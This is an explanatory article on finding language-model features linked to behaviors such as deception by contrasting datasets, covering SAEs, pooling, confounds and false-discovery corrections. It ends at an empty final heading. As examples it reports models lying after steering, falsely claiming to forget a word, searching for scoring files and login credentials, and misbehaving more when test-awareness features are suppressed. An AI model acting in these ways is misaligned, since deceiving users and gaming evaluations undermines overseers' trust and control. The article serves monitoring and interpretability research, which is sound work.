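# Finding behavior-relevant features in language models by contrasting datasets: statistics, confounds and replication

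## Features, contrasts and what a screen can claim

A contrast screen is a way to find which parts of a language model's internal activity relate to a behavior, such as refusing a request or deceiving a user. A researcher runs the model on two datasets, one with the behavior and one without it, measures each candidate part's activity on both, and keeps the parts whose activity differs most. The candidates are usually the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into tens of thousands or millions of pieces, many of which people can label. The result is a short list of features with labels like "secrecy" or "apology". This list is fairly easy to produce, but it is much harder to determine what conclusions it supports.

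### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so a reading taken halfway up the stack contains the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

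A single number in the residual stream rarely means anything by itself. The working hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions, meaning particular mixtures of all the numbers at once, and that a model fits in more directions than it has numbers by letting them overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a typical design, which they trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder takes the activations x at one token and computes one number for each feature i:

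fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ come from training. Wherever the sum inside the brackets is negative, the feature's value is exactly zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from whatever is left:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i in the residual stream and c is a constant. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the feature activations. The penalty makes the activations sparse. On most inputs, a given feature would reduce the error by less than it would add to the penalty, so training pushes its activation to zero.

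Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller dictionary, with 65,536 features from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model.

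Templeton and colleagues use "feature" to mean one coordinate of this code, which other papers call a latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) reserves "feature" for the property of the model that one or several latents may capture. This stricter usage is reasonable because a coordinate's label is not part of the code and has to be added. In the method Jiang and colleagues describe, a language model receives ten phrases that activate the coordinate and ten that do not, then writes a label for what the activating phrases share. Coordinates also do not correspond one-to-one with concepts. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest.

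### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. The quickest way to build one is a difference of means, which subtracts the average activation over examples without the behavior from the average over examples with it. The resulting vector points toward the examples with the behavior, and a new text scores high if its activations lie far in that direction.

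Two other operations intervene on the model. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, either by setting its activation to zero or by replacing it with an average value (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*). If the output changes, the edit caused the change. Reading activations without editing them can't establish causation.

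A difference of means, unlike a dictionary, needs no second network. Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods in a few case studies, building difference probes from the same few positive and negative examples that had led them to a feature. They could not interpret any of the probe directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases steering along a probe direction failed even where steering with the feature had worked. They limit this finding to very small sets of examples, and the comparison might come out differently with thousands.

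### What people use the screens for

The Claude 3 Sonnet study was also an early search for features related to deception, and it found features for treacherous turns, biding time and hiding strength, and secrecy. Because there were millions of features to look through, the researchers used a simple contrast screen, with a handful of texts and no statistics. They wrote several prompts on a concept, kept the features active on all of them, and often discarded those that were also active on "negative" prompts about something else. They filtered this way because the most active features on any one prompt tend to respond to punctuation, syntax or particular words.

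Some of these features strongly affected the model's behavior. When the researchers fixed the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed value, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word. By default, it said it had forgotten the word, although its architecture does not allow this kind of forgetting. When they fixed a feature for inner conflict at twice its highest observed value, the model revealed the word and admitted that it could not forget it.

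Templeton and colleagues nevertheless warned against reading much into the existence of such features, because a model can represent lying without lying itself. Their examples support this. The texts that most activated the treacherous-turn feature included remarks about corporate acquirers who change the terms once a deal closes and prosecutors who break their word. Such a feature may represent betrayal as a subject without influencing the model's behavior.

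Since then the main uses have been auditing, monitoring and steering. The audit in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compared an early and a final snapshot of one model on the same texts and ranked features by how much their activity had grown. On tests of misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content ranked near the top, which suggested that the model increasingly represented those tests as artificial. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies the same ranking to a clean model and a copy with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behavior. Both compare models instead of datasets, but the same questions apply to their lists of top features. Jiang and colleagues used features to describe data and found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models.

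The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic used features to monitor the model. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of contrasting texts to pick out features for deception, reward hacking (exploiting the scoring of a task) and other concepts chosen in advance. During training, Anthropic sampled transcripts and flagged any whose peak feature activation fell in the 99th percentile of a reference set. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for files on how its work would be scored while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active.

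A natural language autoencoder, a network that turns an activation directly into a written explanation, can also fill this role in place of SAE features. An AI investigator used one to help it read transcripts for the internal audit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### The parallel with genomics, and two numbers

Biologists have long run similar screens. A gene-expression study measures the activity of about twenty thousand genes in tissue from patients and from healthy people, then ranks the genes by how much they differ. Screening a language model takes nearly the same arithmetic, with features in place of genes and texts in place of tissue samples. The same kinds of problems can also arise: some of the thousands of genes differ by luck, several samples come from one patient, the laboratory processes the two groups on different days (a batch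 effect), or the top genes fail to reappear in the next group of patients. Following up on a result is easier for language-model researchers, who can usually generate new text easily and edit a feature in the model they screened. A biologist must recruit new patients and can seldom switch off a gene in any of them.

Both fields describe a difference by its size and its p-value, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a feature fires on 30 of 100 refusals and on 20 of 100 compliant answers. The test tries to reject the null hypothesis, which here is that the feature fires equally often on both kinds of text. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this wide, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. For these counts it is about 0.10, so about one experiment in ten would show such a gap even if the feature fired equally often on both. If the researcher collects ten times as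 much text and finds the same rates, 300 of 1,000 against 200 of 1,000, the gap is still 10 percentage points, but the p-value falls to about 0.0000002.

The gap, however, is still ten percentage points. This is the effect size, which measures how large a difference is rather than how surely it differs from zero. For activation strength, the usual effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Averages of 1.3 and 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1 give a d of 0.2. If both sets of values follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen refusal then has a higher activation than a randomly chosen compliant answer only about 56 percent of the time. With enough text, a difference that small will have a tiny p-value, but the feature will still be nearly useless for telling a single refusal from a single compliant answer.

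### Four claims

When someone reports having found "a refusal feature", the phrase can cover any of four claims:

1. The feature differs between these two datasets.
2. It differs because of the target behavior.
3. It tracks the behavior on new data.
4. Changing the feature changes the behavior.

A small p-value supports only the claim that the datasets differ. A hypothetical feature that fires on apologies illustrates how much weaker this is than claims about the feature's role in behavior.

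Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 refusals from a customer-service assistant and 1,000 compliant answers from a coding assistant, both running on the same model. The apology feature fires on 85 percent of the refusals and 5 percent of the compliant answers, a difference far too large to be chance. But the customer-service assistant is instructed to be courteous, and it apologizes just as often when it grants a request as when it refuses one, so the difference comes from the instructions and not from refusal.

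Real rankings contain many candidates for this sort of explanation. On one set of test scenarios in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the ten features that had grown most included "fake or suspicious content" and cautious refusal language, but also word fragments, the colons after field names in a data format, and JavaScript syntax. The ranking does not distinguish the informative features from the incidental ones. Jiang and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in a test where they knew the right answer, because they had made a model answer the same questions in different tones. For the "imaginative" tone, the feature with the largest difference had a label about groups gathering to share stories, which a language model judge scored as unrelated to the tone.

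Suppose instead that both datasets come from one assistant, with the same instructions and matched topics, and that the assistant apologizes when it refuses but seldom otherwise. This time, refusing does cause the difference. But when the researcher tries the feature on logs from the coding assistant, where the model refuses with a flat "I can't help with that", the feature stays at zero. The finding was correct about refusals in the first setting, but the feature doesn't detect refusals in general.

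A feature can also fail on new data by firing too often. In the Mythos Preview work, Anthropic had to discard whole clusters of flagged transcripts because a feature had fired when the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it.

Suppose a model apologizes whenever it refuses, in every setting anyone tries. The apology feature then predicts refusals very well. But when a researcher ablates it, the model still refuses, just without saying "sorry", and when the researcher steers with it, the model apologizes at length and then answers the question. The apology results from the refusal and does not cause it. The feature is still useful for a monitor, which only needs to track refusals on new data, but it can't be used to change whether the model refuses.

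Guo and colleagues ranked the features of Gemma-2-9B by a measure of association with the output and asked the model to complete a sentence about the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact as an illustration, but they also prove that, in general, no score computed only from observed activations and outputs can determine what an edit will do. Ordinary text shows how a model responds only along the directions in which its activations vary, so two models could agree on every observed prompt and still respond differently to an edit that pushes the activations outside those directions.

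Establishing a stronger claim among the four also doesn't establish the weaker ones, since changing a feature can change a behavior even when the feature's activity only weakly predicts it. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic suppressed features and other directions related to recognizing a test, and the rate of misconduct on 100 tempting scenarios rose from zero to at most 8 or 9 percent, depending on the direction. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly produced no misconduct, which is decent evidence that the effect was specific. But when the company checked four of the test-related features on an earlier snapshot of the model, without steering, their activity only weakly predicted which runs would go wrong.

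The direction of a steering effect can be unexpected. The Mythos Preview researchers steered with a feature for unsafe and risky code in an episode where the model had searched for login credentials. Turning the feature down reduced the searching because the model went about its task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue.

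## From two datasets to a ranked list

Most contrast screens follow the same eight steps, and each step involves a choice that can change which features rank highest. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical screen in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, where they looked for features that are active when a text contains step-by-step reasoning.

1. **Collect texts.** They sampled 1,000 reasoning traces and 1,000 passages of general web text.
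2. **Choose token positions.** They cut every text to 64 tokens and used them all.
3. **Encode.** They ran the language model on each text and passed the activations at every token through the SAE's encoder. For most of their six models this gave 16,384 numbers per token.
4. **Reduce.** For each feature, they kept only its highest activation in the text.
5. **Score.** They computed Cohen's d between the feature's 1,000 values on reasoning and its 1,000 values on web text.
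6. **Rank.** They sorted the features by d.
7. **Cut.** They kept the top 100.
8. **Label.** For some of these, a language model proposed a description, based on the tokens and texts that had activated the feature most.

The top 100 features had an average d between 0.6 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset. These are conventionally considered medium to large effects.

### Which tokens to read

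Suppose a researcher obtains deceptive replies by instructing the model to lie. If the screen includes the prompt, features that respond to the instruction will probably rank near the top. Screening only the reply removes the features that fire on the instruction's words, but the instruction still has some influence because a language model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

The researcher could also measure activations only at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the request but has not yet written anything. The wording of the reply can't affect this measurement, but the measurement will miss anything that develops partway through the reply.

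One practical approach is to summarize the prompt and the solution separately, as the pipeline in *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) does. That pipeline uses SAE features to select training data, and it also records text length alongside the features.

### One number per text

A reply of 200 tokens gives 200 values for each feature, which must be reduced to one for the screen. The common choices are the maximum, the mean, and whether the feature fired at all.

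Different ways of summarizing a feature's activations over a reply can give very different values. Suppose a reply has 20 tokens, and the encoder's weighted sum for a feature (before it sets negative values to zero) is 10 at one token and −2 at the other 19. The activations are then one 10 and nineteen zeros, so the maximum is 10, the mean is 0.5, and the feature counts as having fired.

Suppose the researcher saves computation by averaging the model's activations over the 20 tokens and encoding the average once. The weighted sum for the average is (10 − 38)/20 = −1.4, so the feature's value is zero even though it fired strongly at one token. With the simple encoder described earlier, averaging first never gives a higher value than encoding each token and averaging the outputs, and it gives a lower one whenever the weighted sum is positive at some tokens and negative at others.

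A second problem with averaging first is that the training data of a per-token SAE contains no averages. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) measured reconstruction error as a share of the total squared size of the activations. A per-token SAE had an error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on averages. An SAE they trained on averages from the start had an error of 0.097.

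Training on averages may suit some behaviors better. In one example that Der and colleagues picked by hand, a model wrongly wrote that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The per-token features with the largest total activation concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged ones included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, ran a larger test with SAEs trained on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They sampled 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and counted those whose strongest examples shared a stable meaning that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. The share was 34.8 percent for the passage-level dictionary and 17.2 percent for a standard per-token one. So most of the candidates that a screen ranks from a standard dictionary are not high-level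 concepts.

**The maximum rises with text length.** A longer text gives a feature more chances to fire. If a feature fires at random on one token in 1,000, the probability that it fires at least once in n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for a 100-token text and 39 percent for a 500-token text. If refusals average 100 tokens and compliant answers 500, this feature will look strongly linked to compliance even though it fires at random, and so will thousands of others. Length also raises the size of the maximum, since the strongest of ten firings is usually stronger than the strongest of two.

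Ma and colleagues chose the maximum partly to reduce sensitivity to text length. It is less sensitive than a sum, which grows in proportion to length, but it still grows with longer texts. Their own screen avoided this problem because every text had 64 tokens.

**Averaging over a long text dilutes brief activations.** If a feature fires at strength 10 on two tokens, its mean is 1 in a 20-token text and 0.01 in a 2,000-token text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, had this problem with probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, where the harmful part may be a small part of a long prompt. One of their solutions was to use the highest token score. Another was to average scores within sliding windows of ten tokens and use the highest average, which seems like a sensible compromise for SAE features too.

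Direct comparisons of pooling methods disagree. Many of them use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six cases, taking the maximum over tokens gave a lower AUROC than reading the last token, by 0.04 to 0.10. However, they fitted each probe at the last token, so the difference mainly shows that such a probe doesn't transfer to other positions. An SAE encoder trains on tokens from all positions, so it shouldn't have this weakness.

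*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports the opposite result for detecting false statements in long answers. The maximum had the highest average AUROC in all six combinations of model and length limit. On one model, its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

These results are consistent if the best method depends on how the behavior is spread over the text. A factual error may occupy only a few tokens, so the mean dilutes it. Sentiment runs through a whole review, and there Sadeghi and Becker found the mean about as good as the last token. Deception could be a single false clause or a misleading slant throughout, so it's worth running the screen both ways. *Teach the Way It Thinks* keeps both the mean and the maximum for each span.

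Ranking features by their maximum also tends to bring up distinctive details. Der and colleagues gave a language model the labels of a text's top features and asked it to pick that text out of ten. The model chose correctly 95 percent of the time with features ranked by their maximum, and 87 percent with features ranked by their sum. *Latent Terms* (2026), however, found that the sum worked slightly better than the maximum in a search engine built on SAE features, probably because repeated weak activations also carry information.

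### Scoring the features

After pooling, each feature has one value per text. Let m₁ and m₂ be its averages over n₁ deceptive and n₂ honest replies, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and r₁ and r₂ the shares of replies on which it fires. The pooled standard deviation is

s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

and the usual scores are

- mean difference = m₁ − m₂
- Cohen's d = (m₁ − m₂) / s
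- t = (m₁ − m₂) / (s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))
- AUROC = P(a₁ > a₂) + ½P(a₁ = a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the values on a random deceptive and a random honest reply
- firing-rate difference = r₁ − r₂

The table applies them to four features, with invented values on five deceptive and five honest replies. The highest score in each column is in bold.

| Feature | Deceptive | Honest | Mean diff. | d | t | AUROC | Firing-rate diff. |
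|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0, 0, 0, 0, 40 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | **8.0** | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| X | 3, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2.2 | **2.20** | **3.48** | 0.88 | 0 |
| Y | 4, 4, 5, 5, 22 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 5.4 | 0.97 | 1.54 | **1.00** | 0 |
| Z | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | −0.2 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.80 | **0.8** |

W has the largest mean difference because of a single reply. Y separates the groups perfectly, since its lowest deceptive value is above its highest honest one, but the value of 22 inflates the standard deviation and keeps d below 1. X has the largest d because its values vary little within each group. Z fires on every deceptive reply and only one honest reply, but its value on that honest reply is large enough to make its mean difference negative.

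The t statistic ranks the features in the same order as d. Every feature has the same number of texts, so t is d multiplied by the same constant, √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)). The constant grows with more data. It is 1.6 with five texts per group and 31.6 with 2,000 per group, so at the larger size a d of 0.1 gives a t of about 3.2.

Another weakness of the mean difference is that it depends on each feature's scale. A feature whose activations are in the tens can outrank one whose activations stay below 1, even if the second separates the groups better.

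AUROC can be misleading because most SAE features are zero on most texts. Take a feature that fires on 10 percent of deceptive replies and never on honest ones. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.10 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.55, barely above chance, even though every reply it fires on is deceptive. A feature that detects one rare kind of lie would look like this. The formula that Ma and colleagues print counts only strict wins, so it would give this feature 0.10 and a feature that never fires 0 instead of 0.5.

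Some screens use the ratio of firing rates instead of the difference. Ma and colleagues add 0.01 to both rates before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. A feature that fires on 2 percent of one dataset and none of the other gets a ratio of 3, while one that fires on 60 and 40 percent gets about 1.5. Ranking by difference reverses this order, because the first feature's rates differ by 2 percentage points and the second's by 20.

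Real rankings probably disagree less than those in the invented table. When Ma and colleagues re-ranked one model's features by AUROC and by firing ratio, the top-100 lists overlapped substantially with the list by d. However, they required every feature to have a d of at least 0.3, an AUROC of at least 0.6 and a small p-value after correction for the number of tests, which limited how much the rankings could differ. When ties get half credit, the AUROC filter alone excludes any feature that fires on fewer than 20 percent of the reasoning texts.

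### Missing features and misleading labels

A screen can only find features that the SAE has learned and that fire on the texts. If a feature is zero on every text, its standard deviation is also zero and d is zero divided by zero, so the program has to drop it. A large dictionary can have many such features, as did the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Some training methods, including the one Wang and colleagues use, add a loss term that revives inactive features.

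Some features may also have been removed deliberately. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in their dictionary. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that made the SAE, had removed many of the harmful ones. If so, the features needed to screen for deception could be among those removed.

If the list is cut at a fixed number, such as the top 100, it always contains that many features, even if the two datasets don't differ. Cutting at a threshold instead can return an empty list, but the threshold is hard to choose when there are thousands of tests.

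Labeling a feature is the last step, and readers tend to remember the label best. A common method is to show a language model the texts on which the feature was most active. Der and colleagues used 25. But a screen that counts any activation above zero includes weak activations too. If a feature fires on 800 replies, a label based on the top 25 is weak evidence about the other 775.

Wang and colleagues, drawing on Ma and colleagues, illustrate the problem with the word "wait". In a reasoning trace, "wait" often comes just before the model revises its plan, so a feature that fires on such examples might be labeled "backtracking". But the same feature can fire on "Please wait by the entrance" and fail to fire on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which expresses backtracking without the word "wait".

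One way to reduce this risk is to choose the activating phrases for labels at random instead of taking the strongest, as Jiang and colleagues do. Another is to test each finished label, as Wang and colleagues do, on four contexts where the feature is active and four where it isn't. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of active contexts that the label fits and the share of inactive ones that it doesn't. A vague label that fits all four active contexts but also three of the four inactive ones scores 0.4.

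### Data diffing

Jiang and colleagues use a screen of this kind for what they call diffing, which means describing how two collections of text differ. The texts can come from any model or from people. A separate "reader model", Llama 3.3 70B, processes them, and the SAE encodes its activations at layer 50. The features therefore describe how the reader model represents the text, not the internal state of whatever wrote it.

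Using a separate reader model makes no difference when studying tone or formatting, but it seriously limits the study of deception. If two models write the same false sentence, one by mistake and the other to deceive, the reader model's activations will be identical. Diffing those activations can find features of deceptive text, but finding features of a model that is deceiving requires that model's own activations.

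The method uses each feature's maximum activation in a document to record whether the feature fired there. For each feature, it then subtracts the share of documents where the feature fired in one dataset from the share in the other. It keeps up to 200 features whose shares differ by more than 3 percentage points. A language model relabels each of these, and another pass condenses them into at most ten hypotheses, such as that one model's responses more often include requests for missing context.

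The researchers ran the first of two checks on datasets with a known difference. They used the tone test mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones, and a comparison of film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from outside it. GPT-5 then scored how close the labels of the top five features came to the true answer, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The averages were 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. Giving both datasets to GPT-5 and asking for the main difference scored 0.78 and 0.90, so the features had no clear advantage on these easy cases.

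An earlier post by the project's lead authors, Nick and Lily, lists the top three features for several of the tones. For "organized", two labels concerned question-and-answer formats and the third was "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms". This is probably because many of the rewritten responses put the letter Q before each question. Nick and Lily conclude that one has to read the texts themselves, not only the labels.

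The second check was for datasets without a known answer. A language model judged whether each response had the property in the hypothesis, and the researchers counted the hypothesis as valid if the property was more common in the predicted dataset by over 1 percentage point. Many of the differences were far larger. Grok-4 politely offered further help 46 points more often than any other model, and GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38 points more often. In these comparisons of many models, the feature-based method also produced valid hypotheses more often than two methods that relied on language models alone, and it used about a seventh as many tokens.

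This check is good at catching bad labels because the judge reads the text and not the feature. It is much worse at ruling out differences due to chance. If both models have a true rate of 20 percent for some property and each gives 1,000 independent responses, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 1 percentage point in the predicted direction in over a quarter of comparisons. The judge also read the same responses that had suggested the hypothesis, so any chance difference in them would still be there when the judge counted.

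### An example with a known answer

The error rate of a real screen is hard to estimate because nobody knows which features are truly linked to the behavior. In an invented example, we can specify which ones are. Suppose a researcher has an SAE with 65,536 features and collects 2,000 deceptive and 2,000 honest replies from the model under study. They take each feature's maximum activation over each reply and rank the features by t-statistic.

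Suppose also that 50 features are linked to deception and the other 65,486 are not. A feature is linked if its average activity differs between deceptive and honest replies that are otherwise alike. For now, we assume that the replies are independent and that the two datasets match in length, topic, wording and every other nuisance variable. Real datasets rarely meet either condition.

Only about one feature in 1,300 is linked, so there are enough unlinked features for some to make the list by chance. If the researcher keeps the top 100, as Ma and colleagues did, at least 50 will be unlinked even if the screen ranks all 50 linked features first.

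## Testing thousands of features at once

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) describe putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations, and asking it what the people were feeling. They divided the scan into 8,064 small cubes called voxels and tested each one for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

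A test at that level passes about one voxel in 1,000 when there is nothing to find, so about eight of the 8,064 should pass by chance. Sixteen is more than that, but neighboring voxels have similar values, partly because the software blurs the image, so chance findings come in clumps and their number varies a lot from scan to scan. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

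Many studies of living brains skipped this correction. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* that used the same general kind of analysis, and only 193 corrected for multiple tests. Researchers who didn't correct often relied on a strict p-value and a minimum cluster size, assuming that noise would not make several adjacent voxels look active. The salmon result shows why this isn't safe. Similarly, three related features near the top of a ranking can look like three pieces of evidence, but if they fire on the same texts, they will tend to pass or fail together.

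Bennett remarked in a blog post, quoted by Stanford Law School, that almost any scan with 65,000 voxels will have some false positives without correction. In the invented dictionary from the previous section, 50 of the 65,536 features are linked to deception. At p < 0.001, about 65 of the 65,486 unlinked features will pass by chance. Suppose that 40 of the linked features also pass and the other 10 are too weak. The list then has about 105 features, and 62 percent of them are false findings, even though each one's p-value would look impressive alone.

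### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 65,536 features and a rate of 0.05, a feature passes only if its p-value is below 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one unlinked feature passes. It can't exceed the sum of the unlinked features' separate probabilities of passing, however the features are related to one another, so it is at most 5 percent.

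But a rule this strict misses many real effects. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argued that a screen rarely needs such a strong guarantee. A chemist screening compounds for possible drugs, for example, can tolerate a few false leads as long as they don't overwhelm the follow-up work. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, the expected share of false findings among all findings. If there are no findings, the share counts as zero.

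Their procedure takes m p-values and a target rate q, and works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th smallest a cut of i × q/m.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its cut.
4. Keep that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate this with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Nine outcomes had p-values below 0.05, and the five smallest were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, so only the first three pass. Under the new procedure, the fourth has a threshold of 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133 and also passes. The fifth is above its threshold of 0.0167, and the later ones are above theirs. The fourth p-value was for the difference in deaths between the treatments, which is therefore significant under the new procedure but not under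 Bonferroni.

Step 4 sometimes keeps a result whose p-value is above its own cutoff. For example, with two tests, p-values of 0.04 and 0.045, and q = 0.05, the cutoffs are 0.025 and 0.05. Both results pass because the second p-value is below its cutoff, even though the first is not.

If a researcher keeps every feature with a p-value below some cutoff c, the expected number of false findings is at most m × c. Dividing m × c by the number of features kept gives an estimate of the share that are false. The procedure chooses the largest c for which this estimate is at most q.

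In the running example, suppose that the 40 stronger linked features all have very small p-values. At q = 0.05, the p-value cutoff for a list of 42 features is 42 × 0.05/65,536, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. About two unlinked features should fall below that by chance, which brings the total to 42 and makes the list about 95 percent correct instead of 38 percent. The cutoff is 42 times looser than Bonferroni's.

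**The share of false findings varies from list to list.** If lists average two false findings and chance findings arise independently, about one list in eight will have none, while about one in six will have four or more. Benjamini and Hochberg considered controlling the share in each list and explained that no procedure can do so, because if every null hypothesis is true, any list with at least one finding is entirely false.

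**The guarantee covers only the whole list.** If the researcher reports only the six features whose labels mention lying, the share of false positives among them could be much higher than 5 percent, and the procedure sets no limit on it.

A long list can also make chance findings more common. If the deceptive replies happen to be longer, 2,000 features might pass because they respond to length. The cutoff then loosens to about 0.0015, and nearly 100 features with no real difference will pass too. These would make up only the intended 5 percent of the list, but they would outnumber the features the researcher wanted to find.

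The choice between the two corrections depends on how the results will be used. Someone who plans to announce a single deception feature should probably use Bonferroni. If the next step is to test each candidate on new data, a false lead does little harm, and an FDR of 10 or even 20 percent might be fine.

### When features are related

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, but SAE features are not independent. Some are closely related, as in the earlier example of one "San Francisco" feature splitting into eleven narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Even features with unrelated meanings are measured on the same 4,000 replies.

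The number of false findings varies much more when features are correlated. If unlinked features came in groups of 20 identical copies, an average of 65 would still pass at p < 0.001, but in about three groups of 20. The standard deviation of the count would rise from 8 to 36. One screen might have no false findings and the next 100, which would appear to confirm one another.

Dependence between features can also affect the average proportion of false discoveries. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher test statistic for one null feature must not make high values of the others less likely. They could not establish whether this result extends to two-sided tests, which count a difference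 in either direction. Most contrast screens use two-sided tests because a feature that is less active during deception is also of interest.

For two decades, statisticians widely believed that the procedure controlled the FDR for two-sided tests on normally distributed data with any correlations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, July 2026) disproved this with a proof that GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, 96 percent of the hypotheses are null and one random variable affects every test. When this variable is strongly negative, the real effects look larger, so the procedure detects more of them and loosens its significance cutoff. The same shift pushes the null statistics further below zero, where a two-sided test also counts them as extreme. With a target of 0.01, the FDR is above 0.0104.

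That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026) found larger ones in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* At a target of q = 0.05, the worst-case FDR is at least 6.3 percent for two-sided tests (1.26 times the target) and at least 8.1 percent for one-sided tests. The ratio of worst-case FDR to the target grows without limit as the target approaches zero, though very slowly.

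Benjamini and Yekutieli offer a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests. It replaces q with q divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 65,536 features this sum is about 11.7, so a target of 0.05 becomes 0.0043. The resulting cutoff is fairly strict, and when fewer than 12 features pass, it is even stricter than Bonferroni's.

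The table compares these rules in the running example, with 2,000 replies per dataset. The last column gives the probability of detecting a linked feature with a weak effect (a true Cohen's d of 0.15).

| Rule | p-value cut | Smallest observed d that passes | Unlinked features passing, on average | Chance of catching a true d of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, p < 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 65 | 93% |
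| Benjamini–Hochberg, 42 findings | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 2 | 72% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 40 findings | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.15 | 0.2 | 52% |
| Bonferroni | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16 | 0.05 | 42% |

The original procedure seems like a reasonable default for a first screen, since its known failures are so small. The difference between an FDR of 5 and 6.3 percent matters much less than whether the p-values are right. For example, if the replies aren't independent, the p-values will be far too small.

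### Shuffling the labels

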